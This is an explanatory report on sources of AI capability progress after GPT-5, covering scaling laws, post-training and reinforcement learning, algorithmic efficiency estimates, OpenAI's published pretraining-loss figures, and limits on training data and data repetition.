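# Where AI capability progress could come from after GPT-5: training methods, reasoning methods, architectures and the limits of forecasting

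## GPT-5 and the ways a language model can improve

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible continuation is. Software picks one, appends it and runs the network again, building a reply piece by piece. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, works this way, as do Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. Over the previous decade, most progress had come from larger training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. GPT-5 departed from that pattern, and after its cool reception many commentators concluded that the technology had stopped improving. Training a bigger network is only one of several ways to improve a model, so judging that conclusion requires some knowledge of how developers build one.

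### How developers build a model of the GPT-5 class

OpenAI did not publish GPT-5's design. Two days before GPT-5's release, it had released a smaller related model, gpt-oss-120b, for anyone to download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives that model's dimensions.

The model first cuts the input into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 of them. The network looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 2,880 numbers, and passes the vectors through 36 layers. Each layer has two steps. In the first, called attention, each position gathers information from earlier positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each vector, compares the query at one position with the keys before it, and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match the query. This lets the vector for "it" take on information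 about the noun that "it" stands for. In the second step, the network transforms each vector separately. gpt-oss does this with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only 4 of 128 parallel sub-networks. Each token therefore uses only about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters (its learned numbers, also called weights).

After the last layer the network turns the final vector into one score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

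p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all tokens j

This stack of attention and transformation steps is the transformer, the design behind most leading models. The standard form applies the same number of layers to every token, easy or hard. If a problem needs more computation than 36 layers can do, the model has to write more tokens.

The weights start out random. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, sets them by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. The measure of success is the loss, the average error of those predictions:

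loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over N tokens

If a model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss on that token is ln 4, or about 1.39. At a probability of one half, the loss falls to about 0.69. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

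Post-training covers all the training that comes afterwards. The Allen Institute for AI has made every stage of one such process public, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of it. The 32-billion-parameter model went through about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, then 100 billion tokens that included very long documents. This took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips, and post-training took another nine days. The team first fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers with the reasoning written out, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more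 likely. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The team measured gains at each of the three post-training stages.

Current models also learn through reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then invented reasons why that fitted. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

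Extra reasoning helps much more with problems that can be solved step by step than with questions that depend on recalling what the model learned in pretraining. Users can set OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and higher settings produce a longer chain of thought. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, OpenAI measured accuracy of 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% at the three settings. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 85.9%, 88.0% and 90.0%.

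### What GPT-5 was, and why it disappointed

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system made up of a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, smaller versions of both, and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from use, including when users switched models by hand. The company presented the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3, and it planned to merge the two later.

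OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With reasoning on, GPT-5 beat o3 while writing 50 to 80% fewer tokens.

GPT-5's launch went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT without warning, and more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. The router also failed for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Many users reported that even when the router worked, it misjudged which questions needed thought.

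Some of the criticism concerned the pace of progress rather than the launch. In *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, said that each earlier generation had been a massive jump but that "Four to five was not noticeably better." The computer scientist Jiaxuan You said in the same article that the capacity of single models was saturating. The writer Cal Newport made the fullest case in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*. He argued that after GPT-4 the companies kept enlarging their pretraining runs with diminishing gains, and turned to post-training instead. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it, and argued that tuning helps with particular tasks but cannot produce another leap. That September, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated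 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, which seemed to fit Newport's argument.

GPT-5 seemed like a small step in large part because of what people compared it with. They had already used o3 for months, and rival models were close. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench, compared with 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Some older tests could no longer show a large improvement. GPT-4 had raised the MMLU score from GPT-3's 44% to 86%, so no later model could add another 42 points.

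It is fairer to compare successive generations on a measure without a ceiling. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, uses the time horizon developed by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so on this measure progress did not slow. The article sees a possible relative slowdown because the horizon rose 33-fold in the first interval and 27-fold in the second, but the first interval lasted 34 months and the second only 29.

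Part of Newport's argument still holds. The time horizon covers programming, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best, so it could rise steeply there even if progress elsewhere is much slower. The figures also don't show where the gain came from.

### Where a gain can enter

Each stage in the making and running of a model leaves room for improvement, and so does the research behind it.

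- Pretraining can reach a lower loss, through a larger network, more text or a more efficient recipe.
- Developers can get more out of the data they have. Ettinger and colleagues extracted text from millions of academic PDFs and repeated their better documents more often than their worse ones.
- Reinforcement learning can improve, with more and harder tasks, or with ways to score work that no program can check.
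- A model can spend more computation on each question, in a longer chain of thought or in several attempts at once. A version called GPT-5 pro worked in parallel like this, and outside experts preferred it to the ordinary reasoning model on 67.8% of more than 1,000 prompts.
- The network can change: which parameters handle which token, how attention works, whether some of the reasoning happens in the internal vectors without ever becoming text.
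- So can the prediction task. A model could predict many tokens together, a whole idea, or the next state of an environment.
- Models could go on learning after release. GPT-5 could not: its weights stayed fixed once training ended, a gap that Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* connects with the trouble models have in settling into a job the way a new employee does.
- AI systems can speed up the research itself, and with it everything else on this list.

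The routes overlap. A long chain of thought helps largely because reinforcement learning has taught the model to use one, and reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes gets the task right. A new release usually combines several changes, so people outside the company can't easily tell which of them improved a score.

### How far a method has come

There are many ideas for each of these routes, and this report uses three labels to show how mature they are. A method is *in frontier use* if there is good public evidence that at least one frontier model relies on it, where a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its date. The best evidence is a developer's own statement about a released model. The published weights of a sister model such as gpt-oss are strong evidence of how a company usually builds its models, but they do not prove that its flagship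 works the same way. A method is *shown at small scale* if someone has built it into a model well below the frontier and measured a gain over a fair baseline. A method is *proposed only* if it is supported by an argument or a design but no such measurement.

To move from "proposed" to "shown at small scale", a method needs an experiment that holds other factors equal, above all data and training compute. Reaching "frontier use" is harder because the method must still produce a gain in a much larger model, at a cost the developer will accept, and the developer must disclose that it uses the method.

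Small experiments can mislead about that second step. Ettinger and colleagues tested training recipes on small models to choose between them, but found that such models can score no better than chance on some tasks, and that the differences on others are too small to distinguish from noise. They had to pool related tasks, find substitute measures and drop the noisiest tests. A method can also work well but not be ready for a larger model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that this happened with GPT-5, because OpenAI's new post-training techniques were probably not mature enough to apply at the scale of GPT-4.5 and competition left the company no time to wait.

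All three labels depend on what companies choose to reveal, and they reveal little. The GPT-5 system card lists public internet material, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers as training data, but its account of training gives no parameter count, token count or compute figure. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an academic's commentary, speculated that the reasoning model was just a way of querying existing models repeatedly, whereas OpenAI describes a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Falcon pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that GPT-4 had used a router too.

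AI developers are disclosing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, gives an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also notes that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late. Companies reveal especially little about training data and training compute, and they also run models internally that outsiders never see.

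So "untried" can only mean "not publicly known to have been tried". A laboratory may already be using a method that outsiders know only as a proposal, or may have tested it at great expense and dropped it. Outsiders are more likely to miss failures than successes, because a company can advertise a success without explaining it but has little reason to mention a failed experiment.

GPT-5 is now well behind the frontier. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, came from OpenAI's largest training run up to then and scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Newer models have since overtaken it. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models overall, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

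## Lower prediction error from more compute and better recipes

The full name of the loss that pretraining lowers is cross-entropy loss, and its exponential is the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(loss)

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean certainty about every token. The loss also measures how far a model can compress text, because a compression program that gives shorter codes to tokens the model rates as more probable needs only about loss/ln 2 bits per token.

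Developers can lower a model's prediction error by using more compute with their current recipe, or by finding a recipe that achieves more with the same compute. Newport's argument that pretraining had reached diminishing returns was about compute. Returns to compute do diminish, and three years before GPT-5 researchers had already measured how fast.

### What ten times the compute buys

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to their losses:

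L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error added by using a finite network and a finite amount of text. Training takes roughly 6·N·D FLOP.

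The table starts from the team's own model, Chinchilla, and multiplies compute by ten twice, enlarging the network and the text equally.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.124 | 1.814 |

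The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072, and the next lowers it by 0.051. Each removes about 29% of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. The first increase raises the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct token from 14.4% to 15.5%.

Loss also depends on how compute is split between network size and amount of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Under the formula, a network one seventh that size, trained on seven times as much text, would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. The smaller network could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. The constants are specific to one body of text, one vocabulary and one training recipe, so they don't predict the loss on a different test set, though the formula's general shape carries over better.

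Even a fall of 0.07 can matter, because long tasks magnify small differences. If a model gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, it will complete a 200-step argument correctly 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to 37%. This is a simplification, since real models can correct some of their mistakes, but it suggests how a slow fall in prediction error can look like an ability appearing suddenly.

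What developers want to know is what a compute budget buys in test scores once post-training is done. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 7,000 model versions. They looked for the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute, and found that it follows an S-curve:

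attainable score = y0 + H·σ(c + d·log10 C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

C is the pretraining compute, and y0, H, c and d are fitted to the data. At 10^24 FLOP, the attainable accuracy was 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on the hardest problems of the mathematics benchmark MATH. Curves fitted to older models predicted the scores of later ones well on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, the attainable score at fixed compute kept rising. Base models scored close to the attainable level on tests of knowledge but far below it in mathematics, which fits the idea that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training teaches the model to reason with it. Most of the models studied are open models well below the frontier. The method describes what developers have achieved so far, so a new kind of recipe could raise the whole curve.

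### GPT-5's smaller training run and GPT-6's larger one

Each whole-number GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) explains why OpenAI could not easily have used that much. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve users and run experiments.

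OpenAI could also improve performance more cheaply by scaling up post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and it cost far less because the starting amount was so small. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is rough and varies between benchmarks. It covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably went up.

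Scaling up post-training takes relatively little compute only while post-training is small compared with pretraining. One estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would then require as much extra compute as the same growth in pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

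Larger pretraining runs returned to frontier use with GPT-6 Astra, which was trained in a record run. The earlier pause had more to do with the supply of chips and the price of the alternatives than with a limit to scaling. OpenAI credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. LifeArchitect's *GPT-6*, a tracking page, estimates that pretraining ran from about January to July 2026.

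Anthropic has made large gains with smaller training runs. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to IT之家's report on the article, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is at most about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model from early 2023. Anthropic's strongest models may be among the exceptions, but much of the improvement must still have come from something other than the size of the training run.

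### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders had to guess the loss of frontier models until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published them as part of a proposal that developers agree on common limits to how capable their models may become before monitoring catches up. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

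| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | productive use of a chain of thought |
| Models of 2026 | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |

The mathematical ability appeared abruptly. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Nobody had predicted the earlier ones from the loss either. The links in the table were observed afterwards, in a handful of models that also differed in their post-training.

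*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the series, which covers 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. It fits two straight lines, leaving out an internal OpenAI model, and finds a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

The slow average for the earlier period combines a drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5, in 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023, with almost three years in which the loss hardly moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, that only the much larger GPT-4.5 stood out in between, and that the loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. So the factor of seven is partly due to the plateau, and OpenAI's loss had dropped quickly at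 least once before.

GPT-5 came out during that plateau. The commentators who thought in August 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stopped improving were close to right about the models they could see, but wrong to conclude that it could not improve further.

### What could explain the faster fall

The fall in prediction error may come from how it is measured rather than from better models. OpenAI tests on text from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. It did the same for GPT-4.5 because models had already seen many public benchmark questions during training, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. The test set is the same for every model, so it can't have become easier, but the models may have come to suit it better. If a developer trains on a growing share of code, its models' loss on code will fall even if they predict ordinary prose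 no better than before. OpenAI also admits that the set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Because a second company reached that level, a quirk of OpenAI's training data is less likely to explain the fall in prediction error, but a shift towards code at both companies could still explain it. Publishing the loss on several kinds of text, including prose in other languages, would do much to settle the cause.

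A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series doesn't correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens, and each longer token is harder to predict. If a new tokenizer covered the same file with 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token of a model that predicted the file equally well would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. The plateau after GPT-4 might therefore hide some real progress. A tokenizer change is unlikely to explain the fall in 2026, because turning 0.90 into 0.76 would require cutting the same code into about 18% more tokens, which would be an odd choice when longer sequences take more compute to process.

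So most of the fall is probably real. How much of it could compute alone explain? The answer depends on the floor for this test set, which nobody knows. Borrowing the exponents from the 2022 scaling law gives a rough idea of the compute needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 with an unchanged recipe:

- about 6 times as much if the floor is 0.3
- about 18 times if it is 0.5
- about 66 times if it is 0.6

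All three are conceivable for a company that skipped a generation of scaling and then gained access to much larger data centres. But the timing is evidence against crediting the big GPT-6 run with all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 had reached about the level of GPT-4.5 (0.876), and GPT-5.6 Sol was near 0.82, so OpenAI had made more than half of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.76 before GPT-6 Astra came out. Those models may also have used more compute than GPT-5, but better recipes are a natural explanation for at least part of their gains.

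OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Outsiders can't check how much each contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at a similar question, but Anthropic redacted most of its most informative evidence.

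### What the loss leaves out

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ enormously in what they can do. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家 gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
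| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at practically the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models and still scored 12 points below o3. But the comparison is also evidence that pretraining helps, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points without being trained as a reasoning model.

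The dates are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was nearly two years before OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply, and roughly when reasoning models emerged. From 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI's models improved mainly through post-training and longer reasoning. Since then, pretraining has added to those gains.

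OpenAI concedes the point about post-training, which Mint's *Explained* (2026) lists among four caveats in Pachocki's article. Two others are that laboratories use different test sets and training data, which makes their figures hard to compare, and that predicting tokens is not itself a task anyone cares about. The fourth, that the lowest possible loss is unknown, is the most awkward for forecasters. As the loss approaches that floor, the curve will flatten even if the models keep improving, and Pachocki expects that small reductions in loss will then bring larger gains in ability. A future plateau could therefore mean that pretraining has stalled again or that there is little left to predict in OpenAI's code, and forecasters could not tell which from the curve alone. Google DeepMind researchers add in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) that a low score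 does not prove a model accurate.

### How quickly recipes improve

Researchers usually express a better recipe as the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, its multiplier is 2. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, starts from three estimates that seem to agree:

- Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or 2.8 times a year.
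- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year.
- Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year in *Price of Progress* (2025), from the falling prices of open models.

Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence. The third estimate concerns the falling cost of running a model, and Byrnes attributes most of the decline to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As large models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and can then do work that used to require a larger model.

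The objection to Epoch AI's figure rests on another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), as Byrnes describes it. Some improvements save more compute the larger the model is. Suppose that with an old design the distance to the floor shrinks as k/C^p, and with a new one as k/C^q, where q is larger than p and compute C is in units that make the two designs equal at C = 1. To match the new design, the old one needs C^(q/p) units of compute, so the saving is:

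multiplier = C^(q/p − 1)

If q/p is 1.2, the new design saves a factor of 4 at a thousand times the starting scale and a factor of 16 at a million times. An analyst who tracks ever larger models will record steady algorithmic progress, even though the gains came from a single invention followed by years of scaling.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, two changes behaved like this. The transformer replaced an older design, the LSTM, around 2018, and work by Hoffmann and colleagues led to a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Other changes to the core algorithm brought much smaller gains. Byrnes allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five other well-known changes together, and another 2 for whatever the paper missed. Combined, these give less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.

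Gains that depend on scale are real and matter most at the frontier, but this dependence changes the forecast. If progress came from a few inventions that help more at larger scale, it will slow when compute growth slows, whereas progress from a stream of independent inventions could continue even if training runs stayed the same size. Small experiments can also undervalue a method that would work well in a large model.

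Byrnes is less convincing on Amodei. Amodei gave 4 times a year as the rate for 2025 and cited 1.68 for 2020. A steady rise between the two would give a gain of a little over a hundredfold in those five years. That is far easier to believe than the gain from 4 times a year for seven years, which would be more than 16,000-fold. Byrnes takes Amodei to be committed to a factor of at least 3,000 and finds a gain that large incredible. Byrnes considers a reading similar to the steady rise but rejects it as too generous.

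The warning about double counting is stronger. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then returns to 60%. Its engineers can fairly call that last step a 1.5-fold improvement, but multiplying it by the growth in the company's compute counts the new chips twice. Byrnes adds that these savings are limited because no one can use more than 100% of a chip's theoretical speed. Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models, and the argument covers public methods, whereas Amodei can see Anthropic's private ones.

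*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the lower estimate for changes to the model. Patel and Han took a typical open training recipe and a typical public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute and better models a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent. Over six years, the model changes average about 24% a year, close to Byrnes's 30%. Data and model changes together average about 1.9 times a year, well short of 3 or 4.

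These runs were tens of thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla's, and Patel and Han warn against extrapolating the result to frontier models. A small network has little capacity to spare, so careful selection of text helps it more than it would help a large one. Many of the model-side inventions were also meant to keep training stable and memory use manageable in runs that would otherwise fail, rather than to save compute at a fixed size. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure those gains in stability and memory use.

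A comparison of real training costs suggests the same about data. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, tuning the software to the chips 2.5 and better data 8. These factors are guesses that multiply to the total, not measurements.

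Progress can be faster when many people work on one fixed target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. That is roughly fivefold a year, faster than even Amodei's estimate. Part of the speedup came from fitting the software to one set of chips, a kind of gain that Byrnes expects to run out, and the runs are far too short to show whether each trick would help a frontier model. Still, the speedup is hard to reconcile with the view that developers find nearly all the available efficiency gains at once. Two of the most active participants told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

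Frontier developers use both better recipes and larger runs, but the particular changes behind the 2026 fall in loss are not public. This report treats the individual techniques in Patel and Han's work and in the speedrun as shown at small scale unless a frontier developer has disclosed using them. The evidence best supports modest improvement in the core algorithm, perhaps 25 to 30% a year in public work, with larger contributions from data and from designs that help more as models grow. Relying this heavily on data is risky because the supply of human writing grows far more slowly than the computing power used to train on it.

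## Getting more from a limited stock of data

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Frontier developers keep their figures secret, but language-model training sets have historically grown about 2.4-fold a year. In an updated version of their 2022 study *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that indexed web pages held about 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and that this stock grows by at most 10% a year. They consider only 10 to 40% of it good enough to train on after removing duplicates. If these trends continue, training runs will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

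The web version of Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the usable stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure includes a multiplier of three to five to account for developers reusing good text, so the stock of unique text is probably closer to 60 to 100 trillion tokens.

In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end because "we have but one internet". *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) pairs this prediction with a November 2025 remark by Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, who saw "No walls in sight" after Gemini 3. The data shortage had evidently not stopped Google's progress by then.

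Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts AI hardware and training runs, expects the limited supply of data to matter by 2028. Nesov assumes a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP and a mixture-of-experts model that uses one thirtieth of its parameters for each token. Such a model would ideally have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 900 trillion tokens. That is 4.5 times the 200 trillion unique tokens that Nesov assumes exist, perhaps half of them text. A developer could instead make the model about 2.1 (√4.5) times larger and train it on all the available data about 2.1 times.

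The estimate depends heavily on the ideal number of tokens per active parameter, r. Since training takes about 6·N·D FLOP, the ideal amount of text for a compute budget C is:

D = √(r·C/6)

Nesov uses a ratio of 240 training tokens per parameter, extrapolated from much smaller runs. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20, the same run would need only about 260 trillion tokens, and the data shortage would almost disappear.

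### Repeating the data

A developer that runs out of text can train on it again. Each full pass over the data is an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, is the origin of a common rule of thumb that up to four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text. Its formula counts repeated tokens at a discount:

effective tokens = U·(1 + k·(1 − exp(−R/k)))

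Repeating a dataset of U unique tokens for more epochs never raises the effective amount of training data above U·(1 + k), where k is a fitted constant.

The formula cannot describe harmful repetition, which Muennighoff and colleagues saw when the loss of models trained for 44 epochs started rising partway through training. Such models overfit, memorising their training text at the expense of patterns that hold in new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty to the ordinary scaling law. In its simplest form, the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant, so it grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique text.

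Accounting for repeated data changes how a developer should divide its compute between model size and training epochs. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the best choice under a scaling law that ignores repetition is a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs. Under Lovelace and colleagues' law, it is 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. They trained both models, and the larger one reached a lower perplexity, 17.7 compared with 20.4.

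Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs in short training runs, and after about ten in runs with 300 tokens per parameter. They also fitted the loss that repetition adds, compared with training on fresh text throughout:

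added loss = 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = R·N/U

For Nesov's 2028 model, the penalty given by the formula depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Counting only the 7.9 trillion active parameters gives a negligible penalty of about 0.002 in loss per token. The penalty rises to about 0.08 if all 240 trillion are counted, which is roughly the improvement Chinchilla would have gained from ten times the compute. Chai and Xiong's results can't show which count is right, because their models had at most about 2 billion parameters and did not use a mixture of experts.

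How the data is repeated also matters. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which repeated documents made up a tenth of the training tokens. The worst case was a moderately sized set of documents repeated many times, which wasted about a third of the compute.

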